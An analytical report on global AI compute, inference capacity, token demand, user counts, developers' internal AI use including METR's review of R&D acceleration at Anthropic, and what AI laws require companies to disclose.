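Measured by chips' peak arithmetic speed, the total stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's data on chip sales. Juniewicz and You (2026) calculate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total stock will slow toward the same rate. Epoch AI saw some signs of a further slowdown, but they weren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

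Growth can vary widely from quarter to quarter. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) reports that Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, doubled its shipments to about 2 million H100e in one quarter of 2026. The number of chips rose only 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips. The May capacity estimate doesn't include any of these chips because it covers only Nvidia's.

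Peak arithmetic speed is also a poor guide to how many tokens a chip can serve, because decode depends heavily on memory. Epoch AI introduced its Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to correct for this. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. The index fixes the workload, models how much of it each chip can serve, and expresses the result as an equivalent number of GB300s.

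Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on the agent workloads in the index, although its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. Capacity also depends on how the chips are connected. A GB300 in a 72-chip rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300, which uses the same silicon but sits in a group of eight.

Memory explains much of the difference. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them has 640. Kimi's parameters take 500, which leaves 140 for users' KV caches. A 128,000-token context needs about 4.5 gigabytes, so the server can hold 31 such contexts, or about four per chip. A GB300 rack has 20.7 terabytes and can hold about 4,500, or 63 per chip. That is a 16-fold difference per chip before counting the GB300's greater speed, though Epoch AI calculates the index differently.

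Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports tests in which a GB300 could support 57.5 coding agents at once and an H200 only 1.4. The H200 is an H100 with more memory, so this ratio of about 41 to 1 is even larger than the index suggests. Per megawatt, the article's figures give a ratio of about 24 to 1.

Multiplying the index by chip sales gives the growth in capacity for agents. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) finds that this capacity rose 4.6-fold, while 8-bit compute rose 2.6-fold. An invented fleet shows how the two can differ so much. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and 10,000 GB300s, then buys another 20,000 GB300s:

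| | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit compute, in H100e | 125,000 | 175,000 | 1.4-fold |
| Capacity for agents, in GB300s | 14,000 | 34,000 | 2.4-fold |

Measured by arithmetic speed, the older chips still make up more than half of the fleet after the purchase, but they add little to its capacity to serve agents. Two companies with the same number of H100e could therefore differ several-fold in how many agents they can serve, depending on the age of their chips.

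Some of the 4.6-fold growth comes from replacing eight-chip servers with 72-chip racks. That change can happen only once, so extrapolating the rate is risky unless later generations bring similar gains. The 4.6-fold figure is also specific to agents. For work that depends mainly on arithmetic, such as prefill without caching, the 2.6-fold growth in compute is the better guide.

### Is a shortage coming?

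Epoch AI argued in May, mainly from growth rates, that a "compute crunch" was near, if not already under way. It expected the number of tokens the world's chips could serve to grow 3.4-fold a year, in line with their computing speed. Memory bandwidth was growing faster, at 4.1-fold a year, so it wouldn't be the limit for long. Demand seemed to be growing about tenfold a year, judging by Google's announcements and the worldwide estimate.

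Epoch AI also considered how much software engineers might use. It started with the 14 million who use AI daily, 47% of about 30 million worldwide. If each used as many tokens as an average Meta employee, about a million output tokens a day, they would need roughly 0.16 billion a second. If each spent the full $300 a day that Apple reportedly allows some engineers on Kimi K2.6, they would need 4 billion a second. That is more than the chips could deliver with long inputs, and two-thirds of what they could deliver with medium ones.

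The top of this range is unrealistically high as an estimate of demand at current prices. Fourteen million engineers spending $300 on each of 250 working days would spend more than $1 trillion a year, while customers were spending about $120 billion a year on all generative AI in early 2026. Apple's figure is also a limit for some engineers, and few may reach it.

The comparison with long inputs is inconsistent, because Epoch AI assumed 25 input tokens for each output token when it converted Meta's tokens and Apple's dollars into output. With 128 input tokens instead, the same usage at Meta contains a fifth as much output, and the same $300 buys about a quarter as much at the Kimi prices and 80% cache rate Epoch AI assumed. Demand would then be between 0.03 and 1.1 billion output tokens a second. The top of that range still exceeds the chips' capacity of 0.5 billion, but the bottom is only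 6% of it.

The corrected shares of capacity, 2.8% to 7.8%, which seem to put a shortage years away, assume a fairly small model and no other use for the chips. GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much as Kimi K2.6 per output token. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps half of its price as gross margin and that Moonshot sells close to cost, which would make GPT-5.5 about 3.75 times as expensive to run. If all demand were for models like GPT-5.5, and half of the chips were used for R&D, the shares would rise 7.5-fold, to between 21% and 58%.

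With steady growth, the time until demand catches up with supply is

**Years = ln(capacity ÷ demand) ÷ ln(demand growth ÷ supply growth)**

| Assumptions | Short inputs (8,000 tokens) | Long inputs (128,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Demand grows tenfold, supply 3.4-fold | 3.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Demand grows 6.7-fold, supply 3.4-fold | 5.3 years | 3.8 years |
| As in the first row, with costlier models and half the chips doing R&D | 1.5 years | 0.5 years |

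The years count from about the start of 2026. The second row uses the 6.7-fold growth in Google's announced volume between May 2025 and May 2026, which is well below tenfold. If capacity for agents grows 4.6-fold, which is Li's newer figure, and demand grows tenfold, the 2.4 years for long inputs become 3.3.

So Epoch AI's token figures neither establish nor rule out that a shortage was near. Repeated input from agents may also make demand seem to grow faster than it does, probably by a lot. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that agents sent 79% of the router's tokens by November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025, and that agents reread their own work dozens or hundreds of times. OpenRouter's weekly volume rose from 5.4 trillion to 250 trillion tokens over that period, but the computing needed to serve it must have grown by less.

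Companies' actions and statements are better evidence of a shortage. Anthropic reduced limits at peak hours, and Google said in July that it was short of capacity. Companies can run short even if only a small share of the world's capacity is in use, because they can't simply borrow chips that another company uses to recommend videos or train its next model. Demand also peaks during the day, and the most popular models are larger than Kimi. Shortages at particular companies seem well established, but a worldwide shortage is still a forecast.

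Epoch AI expected a shortage to raise prices for the largest models without cutting off ordinary users. It predicted that most people would move to smaller models, which improve quickly enough to match today's best models before long. The group's later work is consistent with this prediction. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling faster than prices had for any other transformative technology. It also estimated that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models, though this figure was an upper bound.

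### From tokens back to chips

Turning a token volume into a number of chips takes one formula:

**H100e = tokens per second × 2 × active parameters ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization)**

An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second. Take Google's 1.2 billion tokens a second, and suppose that its average model has 30 billion active parameters and that its chips reach 30% of their peak speed. The tokens need 1.2 billion × 2 × 30 billion = 7.2 × 10^19 operations a second, and

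**7.2 × 10^19 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15 × 0.3) ≈ 120,000 H100e**.

That is less than 1% of the world total, which had passed 15 million H100e by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

Two other throughput figures give a rough check on this result. Epoch AI's calibrated rack processes 3.6 million tokens a second, counting input, and provides about 182 H100e of compute. At that rate per H100e, Google's tokens would need only 60,000 H100e. At the average for DeepSeek's chips, about 5,000 tokens a second each, they would need 240,000.

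Those figures differ by a factor of four, but all of them assume models of similar size. Google doesn't disclose how large its models are or which of them produce most of its tokens. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption changed | H100e needed |
|---|---|
| None (30 billion active parameters, 30% utilization) | 120,000 |
| 10 billion active parameters | 40,000 |
| 100 billion active parameters | 400,000 |
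| 300 billion active parameters | 1.2 million |
| 10% utilization | 360,000 |
| 60% utilization | 61,000 |
| 80% of tokens cached, at no computing cost | 24,000 |

Model size and utilization affect the estimate most, and errors in them multiply. With 300 billion active parameters and 10% utilization, the estimate is 3.6 million H100e. With 10 billion parameters, 60% utilization and 80% of tokens cached, it is about 4,000. The formula also leaves out attention. In Epoch AI's results, a token in a 128,000-token request took almost three times as much chip time as one in an 8,000-token request.

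The 120,000 figure can't show what share of Google's compute goes to inference, even if it is right. Dividing it by the roughly 5 million H100e that Google owned at the end of 2025 gives 2.4%, but those chips also run recommendation and advertising systems, whose work probably doesn't appear in Google's token counts, and Google's cloud customers use them to run their own models. The calculation also covers average use, whereas Google has to keep enough chips ready for the busiest hour. Finally, the chips were counted in December 2025 but the tokens in May 2026.

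The formula is more useful for testing other people's claims. If an analyst claims that half of Google's 3.4 million operating H100e are producing the tokens it announces, the average model would need about 420 billion active parameters at 30% utilization, 13 times as many as Kimi K2.6. At 10% utilization, it would need 140 billion. Much of Google's volume comes from search summaries and free users, whom it has been moving to its smallest models. The analyst would therefore have to explain why the average model is so large or why the chips are so poorly used.

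## Counting users and developers' internal use

Companies publish user counts more often than any other usage figure, but the counts are a poor guide to compute. Companies count users in different ways, and one user can need far more compute than another. User counts also leave out developers' internal use of their own models.

### The newest counts

OpenAI said on September 29, 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). That is a third more than the 900 million it had in late February. On July 31, OpenAI had announced "more than one billion active users", but that figure covered all of the company's products, including its programming tool Codex, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). OpenAI also didn't say in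 the announcement whether "active" meant weekly or monthly, so the July figure isn't comparable to the other two.

| Service | Users | Period counted | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | Week | September 2026 |
| Gemini app | 950 million | Month | July 2026 |
| Gemini app | Over 1 billion | Month | October 2026 |
| Meta AI | 1 billion | Month | May 2025 |
| Doubao and DeepSeek | Roughly 150 million each | Month | August 2025 |
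| Claude | About 40 million customers | Twelve months | September 2026 |

The figures for Meta AI and the two Chinese chatbots are more than a year old, so they are probably well out of date. The Chinese figures are also estimates by an outside research firm, QuestMobile. The Claude figure is Sacra's count of customers, not users.

Even comparisons of user milestones depend on definitions. BNN Bloomberg's article says that Facebook took six years to reach a billion users, while The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* gives eight and a half. The longer figure is right if counted from Facebook's launch for students in 2004, and the shorter one fits a count from 2006, when anyone could join. Facebook was also counting monthly users, and a billion of those is an easier target than ChatGPT's billion weekly users.

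### Why the counts can't be added

Suppose 100 people use a chatbot during a four-week month. Forty use it every week, and the other 60 use it in only one week each, 15 per week. The chatbot then has 100 monthly users but 55 weekly users. If ChatGPT's users followed the same pattern, its 1.2 billion weekly users would correspond to about 2.2 billion monthly users. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real pattern, so outsiders can't reliably convert one count into the other.

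Adding ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users to Gemini's 1 billion would also double-count people who use both. If every Gemini user also used ChatGPT, the two services together would have 1.2 billion users, not 2.2 billion.

Accounts and seats also make users hard to count. Someone with a personal account and a work account may count as two users, while a family that shares one account may count as one. A business seat lets one employee use a service, and companies often buy seats that nobody uses. If a company buys 10,000 seats and 6,000 employees use them, the seller can truthfully report 10,000 seats, 6,000 users or one business customer. In its July announcement, OpenAI reported more than two million businesses alongside its billion users, but the billion presumably already includes many of the people at those businesses.

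Companies can choose whichever measure suits them unless the law requires a particular count, so it is worth checking that two announcements use the same measure before calculating a growth rate from them.

### What developers' own studies measured

Developers can see what people do with their models, and two have published large studies of this use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), by OpenAI staff and academic economists, draws on a sample of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Language models classified one message from each conversation, so the researchers didn't have to read the messages. The team compared the models' classifications with human judgments on a public set of chatbot conversations.

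Practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of messages, and programming only 4.2%. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year. The study also gives a rare figure for how much people use a chatbot. In July 2025, about 700 million weekly users were sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each.

The study covered only ChatGPT's consumer plans. It left out business and education accounts, the API, people who said they were under 18, deleted conversations and users who had opted out of having their messages used for training. Excluding business accounts must lower the measured share of work use, so the 73% doesn't describe all use of OpenAI's models.

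Anthropic publishes a similar series called the Economic Index. Its September 2025 edition used a million conversations from Claude's consumer service and a million records from Anthropic's API. A language model matched them to a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 36% of the conversations and 44% of the API records. In 77% of the API records, customers had handed over a task for Claude to complete, compared with about half of the consumer conversations. The sample excluded Claude's business plans and customers who used Claude through a cloud company's service.

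Both studies count each message or conversation once, however long it is, so their percentages aren't shares of compute. Suppose that a programming message takes 50 times as many tokens as any other kind, because the model has to read a large amount of code. Programming's 4.2% of messages would then be 69% of the tokens:

**(4.2 × 50) ÷ (4.2 × 50 + 95.8) ≈ 69%**

If programming messages took only 20 times as many tokens, their share would be 47%. Using the study's topic percentages to divide up OpenAI's compute would therefore give a badly wrong answer.

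### What surveys add

Surveys can reach people missing from one company's records, including those who don't use AI. The Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,100 US adults in early 2025 and found that 34% had ever used ChatGPT. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. In early August 2025, just under 10% had.

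These results don't conflict, because the surveys asked very different questions. Pew's figure includes someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023, whereas the Census Bureau asked only about the previous two weeks. The bureau's question might also miss an employee who drafts emails with a personal account, because the manager filling in the survey may not know about it or may not count it as producing anything.

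The bureau's figure is also a share of businesses, and most businesses are small. A group of 100 firms might include 90 with five employees each and 10 with 1,000 each. If only the 10 large firms use AI, the adoption rate is 10%, but 96% of employees work for a firm that uses it.

Neither survey measures how intensively people use AI, so a company that buys one subscription and a company that runs thousands of agents both answer yes.

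### Tokens per person

The best public figure for heavy use comes from Meta. Epoch AI reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion input and output tokens in one month, an average of 706 million each.

For comparison, an average ChatGPT user sends 26 messages a week, or about 112 a month. If each message involves 400 output tokens and 1,600 input tokens, including the developer's standing instructions and the earlier conversation, the monthly total is about 224,000 tokens.

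The gap between the Meta employees' usage and the chatbot user's depends on which tokens are counted. The table below uses Epoch AI's assumption that Meta's employees have 25 input tokens for each output token. It also assumes that the servers have already cached 95% of the employees' input, as might be the case for agents, and half of the chatbot user's input.

| Tokens per month | Average Meta employee | Average ChatGPT user | Ratio |
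|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 706 million | 224,000 | 3,150 |
| Output only | 27 million | 45,000 | 600 |
| Output and uncached input | 61 million | 134,000 | 450 |

The last row comes closest to a ratio of compute, if both people use the same model. If Meta's employees use a model with ten times as many active parameters, the ratio of compute is about 4,500.

Meta's 85,000 employees used as many tokens in total as 268 million average chatbot users. But adding those employees to ChatGPT's user count would increase it by less than 0.01%.

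Averages also hide large differences within each group. If a tenth of Meta's employees used 90% of the tokens, those 8,500 people would have averaged about 6.4 billion each, and everyone else 78 million. Someone who sends ChatGPT two messages a week uses about 17,000 tokens a month but still counts as one weekly user.

A small change in the number of heavy users can therefore affect token use more than a large change in the total number of users. Take a service with 100 million users, of whom 1% use 100 million tokens a month each and the rest use 224,000 each. It processes about 122 trillion tokens a month. If another 1% become heavy users, that rises to about 222 trillion, even though the number of users hasn't changed.

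Multiplying a user count by an assumed number of tokens per user still gives a rough range. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users each send 112 messages a month at 2,000 tokens a message, the service processes about 270 trillion tokens a month. At 10,000 tokens a message, which is plausible if many answers involve web pages or long reasoning, it processes about 1,340 trillion. OpenAI's API was processing about 650 trillion tokens a month in March 2026, so the user count isn't enough to tell whether ChatGPT or the API handles more tokens.

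### Internal use as a sign of AI-driven research

Meta's token use also shows that whether work counts as internal use can depend on whose model does it. When a Meta employee uses Claude, Anthropic can count the tokens as service to a customer. If Meta moved the same work to its own models, it would become internal use at Meta and drop out of Anthropic's figures.

Developers' internal use of AI matters most when it is for AI research. A shift of compute toward internal inference could mean that AI agents are doing more of that research, which is one reason Chan and colleagues want developers to track how much of their compute goes to internal inference.

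A rise in internal inference isn't enough evidence by itself, because a growing company uses more of everything. Chan and colleagues therefore want to compare it with external inference. Here are four invented years for one developer:

| | Internal inference | External inference | Internal ÷ external |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |
| Company doubles in size | 20 | 80 | 0.25 |
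| Research agents also take on more work | 40 | 80 | 0.50 |
| Customers leave, research stays the same | 10 | 20 | 0.50 |

The ratio is correctly unaffected by the growth in the second row and reflects the change in the third. But it gives the same result in the fourth row as in the third, even though research hasn't changed in the fourth. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that market conditions and investors' demands can affect the ratio. More efficient models can cause the opposite error. If agents learn to do the same research with a third of the tokens, internal inference could fall while AI does more of the work.

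Developers could collect this data fairly easily. Chan and colleagues expect that developers already track their compute closely to control costs. Sorting the data is harder. One program could label the jobs that staff submit to a cluster, and another could classify the logs of internal agents and chats. Companies organize research differently, though, so their categories may not match.

Chan and colleagues also propose tracking compute's share of all R&D spending, which should rise as AI replaces human labor. By rough figures, OpenAI spent about $8 billion of its $19 billion in R&D expenses on compute in 2025, a little over 40%. A larger training run or higher chip prices would also raise this share, so it is most informative alongside the split between training and internal inference.

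### Anthropic's figures for its own research

Anthropic has tried several ways to measure how much its staff rely on AI, including a staff survey cited in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticized the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions, and cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

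In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure based on work records instead. Claude led about 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated each task on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, and none of it was fully autonomous.

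This method is better than asking people for their impressions, but a Claude model judged how much Claude had contributed, and its estimates could be consistently too high or too low. Written records may also overrepresent coding and underrepresent decisions made in conversation.

The 26% figure for AI-led work is more than twice the 12% of R&D compute that EconoTimes gives for AI-driven work in mid-July, but it isn't a share of compute. If the two figures covered the same work, and each task counted equally toward the 26%, the average AI-led task would have used about 40% as much compute as the average other task. That would make sense if people still directed the largest training runs. But the figures cover different dates, and "led" and "AI-driven" may not mean the same thing.

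The 12% probably doesn't measure internal inference either. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic analyzed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August, which permits a rough check:

1. In the earlier example of a 20-step agent, each step processed an average of 15,000 tokens. A billion steps would therefore process 15 trillion tokens, or about 5.6 million a second.
2. With 100 billion active parameters and 30% utilization, that takes about 1,900 H100e, even with no caching.
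3. If Anthropic had a million H100e and used 70% of them for R&D, 12% of the R&D compute would be 84,000 H100e.

The second result is about 44 times smaller than the third. Larger models or longer inputs could explain part of the gap, and the billion decisions may be an incomplete count. But most likely, "AI-driven" compute includes the experiments and training that agents launched as well as the tokens they processed. If so, Anthropic's 12% is a useful measure of automation, but it can't be used as the internal inference figure that Chan and colleagues' comparison requires.

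### What METR could publish

An outside evaluator, METR, has now seen much more of this data than the public has. It had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic for a little over 11 weeks, ending in late October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on training compute, headcount, benchmark scores and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's own list of what it saw, which includes training compute "in each domain".

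METR was free to publish its main conclusions. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence for this comes mostly from Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the estimate fell to 1.4.

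METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anyone tracking AI progress from outside estimates of compute would therefore have missed the acceleration.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the removed material. METR could say that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, but readers can't check the reasoning.

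METR's access exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private numbers that one leading indicator implied 1.97. "Not yet two" was literally consistent with that, but "about two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

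As part of the assessment, METR had planned to check how Anthropic splits its compute between capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic's own figure for safety, about 6% of R&D compute in one week of July, therefore remains unverified.

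## Getting better data from companies

METR saw Anthropic's internal data by agreement, so Anthropic could remove findings and drop a topic. A legal duty to report wouldn't depend on the developer's consent. Several AI laws already impose such duties, but they cover how developers build models and manage risks, and require little information about how much people use the models.

### What AI laws require

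*Article 53* of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents, which include a model's number of parameters, training compute and "known or estimated energy consumption", but not its total inference compute, tokens processed or number of users.

Energy consumption is the item on the list closest to inference compute, but it's unclear whether it includes the energy used for inference. A developer that doesn't know its model's energy consumption may estimate it from "computational resources used", and the list mentions only the computational resources used for training. A developer could therefore argue that a training figure is enough.

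The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act, includes a standard documentation form. On this form, developers report how many operations a model needs for a stated task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. Calculating a model's total inference compute also requires its token volume, which the form leaves out. For example, a model with 32 billion active parameters needs about 6.4 × 10^15 operations for 100,000 tokens, ignoring attention, so processing a quadrillion tokens a month would take about 6.4 × 10^25 operations a month. Developers don't have to publish what they report. The code only encourages them to consider it, as *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) points out.

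*Article 53* also requires authorities to keep the information they receive confidential. It lets the European Commission set methods for measuring training compute and energy, and amend the list of required information as technology develops. The Commission could perhaps add inference compute to that list without a new law, but the public still wouldn't see the figures.

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists the criteria the Commission considers when deciding whether a model is powerful or influential enough for the act's stricter requirements. Two of them concern user numbers. One is the number of registered end-users. Under the other, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Neither criterion creates a regular count. The second wouldn't distinguish a model with 10,000 business users from one with a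 million, and it includes businesses that have access but never use the model. The annex mentions tokens only as a measure of dataset size.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. According to Chan and colleagues, developers must also describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A developer can do this without disclosing how much compute its internal agents use. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, also focus on safety frameworks and incident reports. The Illinois law will also require annual independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first for a US state.

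| Law or code | Inference compute | Tokens processed | Users | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | No | No | No | No |
| EU code's documentation form | For a benchmark task | No | No | Only if the developer chooses |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | No | No | A criterion, not a regular count | No |
| California SB 53 | No | No | No | Safety frameworks are |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No | No | Safety frameworks are |
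| Illinois SB 315 | No | No | No | Safety frameworks are |
| EU Digital Services Act | No | No | Monthly average in the EU | Yes |

### The count of ChatGPT search users

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the only law in the table that produces a regular public usage figure, though it was not written for AI developers. It requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average number of monthly users in the EU, and imposes stricter rules on services with at least 45 million. OpenAI reports a count for ChatGPT's online search features. The latest, in OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, is about 185.6 million for the six months to September 30, 2026.

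| Period or date | Monthly users in the EU | Growth since previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as of October 31, 2024 | 11.2 million | |
| Six months to March 2025 | 41.3 million | 3.7-fold |
| Disclosed in October 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.9-fold |
| Six months to March 2026 | 159.1 million | 1.3-fold |
| Six months to September 2026 | 185.6 million | 1.2-fold |

The first two figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, the third from Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) and the fourth from Search Engine Journal. The four figures form one of the longest usage series for any AI product and show growth slowing sharply.

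If growth was steady, a six-month average is close to the level at the middle of the period, about three months before its end. The last two averages are 17% apart, so three more months of growth at that pace would bring the level to about 200 million at the end of September. This correction can be far off when growth changes. The same correction to the 120.4 million figure would have given 206 million, well above the average for the next six months.

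The count covers people who actively view or interact with the service, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT search grows rapidly in Europe*. It doesn't show how much they use the service, and it leaves out ChatGPT users who never search. Dividing the count by ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide therefore wouldn't give the EU's share.

OpenAI warns that its figure for ChatGPT search's monthly users in the EU is only for complying with the Digital Services Act (DSA) and that nobody should rely on it for other purposes. The figure is no use for estimating compute, but it is a reasonable minimum for ChatGPT's total monthly users in the EU, since that total includes people who use search. The minimum could be too high if OpenAI counted many people twice.

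The DSA's definitions also fit chatbots poorly. OpenAI's user count was far above 45 million by October 2025, but regulators still had to decide whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links is a search engine. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the stricter rules (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, 2026). ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to come under the act (Schumacher, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*, 2026).

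Companies report in different ways even under the same law. Search Engine Journal gives an approximate average for ChatGPT search, an estimated average for Roblox (46.6 million) and an upper limit for Reddit ("no more than 57.2 million").

### How much developers disclose voluntarily

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* has scored major developers on 100 indicators since 2023. In the latest edition, from December 2025, the average score fell to about 41 out of 100, from 58 the year before. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

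Nine of the indicators concern compute and five concern usage data:

| Developer | Compute | Usage data |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 80% |
| Writer | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 44% | 0% |
| Meta | 22% | 0% |
| Amazon | 11% | 20% |
| Google | 11% | 0% |
| xAI | 11% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 0% | 60% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 20% |
| **Average of all 13 developers** | **26%** | **25%** |

Google's 11% score comes from a single point, which it earned for disclosing that it uses its own computing clusters. Wan and colleagues observe that the developers of the models thought to use the most compute are also the most secretive about how much they use.

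A company can score highly on the index without publishing the figures an analyst needs. The compute indicators all concern building a model, so a developer could score 100% on these without disclosing anything about inference for customers. Wan and colleagues also found that no company publishes detailed statistics on how much people use its main model, although Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 100% for usage data. Writer probably got this score because the index gives credit to companies that explain why they don't have certain information and name who does. IBM and Writer both said they lack data from the companies that deploy their models.

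Still, some developers, such as IBM and Writer, have disclosed a good deal about costs. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run. Neither company competes at the frontier, so they probably risk less by publishing such figures than OpenAI or Anthropic would.

### What developers could report now

Developers already collect most of the data for a token count, because they need it for billing. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that all four meter the tokens in each request and account separately for cached input and hidden reasoning. Anthropic, for example, gives customers separate counts for input, text saved to the cache, text read from the cache, output and reasoning. Adding up these records over three months would produce totals that no leading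 developer publishes.

Ansari rates this metering as deployable today and expects that companies could soon comply if a regulator required it. The rating means only that the meters exist, and doesn't guarantee honest reporting. Ansari's review covers API requests, but developers presumably also meter subscriptions, since they enforce usage limits on them. Energy use would be harder to report because none of the four providers offers a figure for each request.

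Breaking compute down by purpose takes more work, but Chan and colleagues rate it as moderately to highly feasible. They also rate the data as highly sensitive.

Here is what a short quarterly report could look like, for an invented developer.

**Period:** July 1 to September 30, 2026. **Publication date:** December 31, 2026.

**Compute.** One unit is a million H100e-hours, where an H100e-hour is one H100e available for one hour.

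| Category | Units | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 180 | Final runs for models the company plans to release |
| Later training | 70 | Adjusting those models' parameters after pretraining |
| Generating training data | 330 | Reinforcement learning attempts and synthetic data |
| Experiments | 440 | Trial runs and models the company won't release |
| Evaluation | 90 | Testing models |
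| Internal use | 220 | Employees' chats and agents, of which 150 for AI research |
| Service to customers | 770 | Free and paid use on the company's own service |
| Idle or under repair | 100 | Available chips with no job |
| **Total** | **2,200** | |

Third-party inference took another 150 units, which the total excludes.

**Tokens.** The counts are in trillions, use the developer's own tokenizer and exclude third-party inference.

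| | Customers | Internal use | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 600 | 100 | 50 |
| Cached input | 2,400 | 900 | 100 |
| Visible output | 60 | 12 | 40 |
| Hidden reasoning | 90 | 18 | 160 |
| **Total** | **3,150** | **1,030** | **350** |

**Users.**

- Weekly: 60 million accounts that sent at least one request in a week, averaged over 13 weeks
- Monthly: 95 million accounts that sent at least one request in a calendar month, averaged over three months
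- Business seats: 4 million in weekly use, already included in the weekly total

**Changes since the last report:** none to categories, tokenizer or user definitions.

Readers could apply whichever definition of inference they preferred, from serving customers alone (35% of this developer's compute) to everything that involves running a trained model (64%). They could also calculate that the developer produces about 195,000 output tokens for customers per H100e-hour, and track that number from quarter to quarter.

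### Secrecy and help to rivals

Companies have commercial reasons to keep some of these numbers private. Suppose the hypothetical developer earned $6 billion from its own service during the quarter. Anyone could then calculate an average price of $1.90 per million tokens. At $2 per H100e-hour, serving customers would have cost about $1.5 billion, which implies a margin of 74%. A large customer could use that margin to demand a discount.

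**Ranges** would make such calculations less precise, but they are good enough for correcting wild estimates. The developer could report, for example, only that serving customers took between 25% and 50% of its compute. Ranges are poor for following trends, because readers would miss a rise from 26% to 49% but could mistake a rise from 49% to 51% for a major shift.

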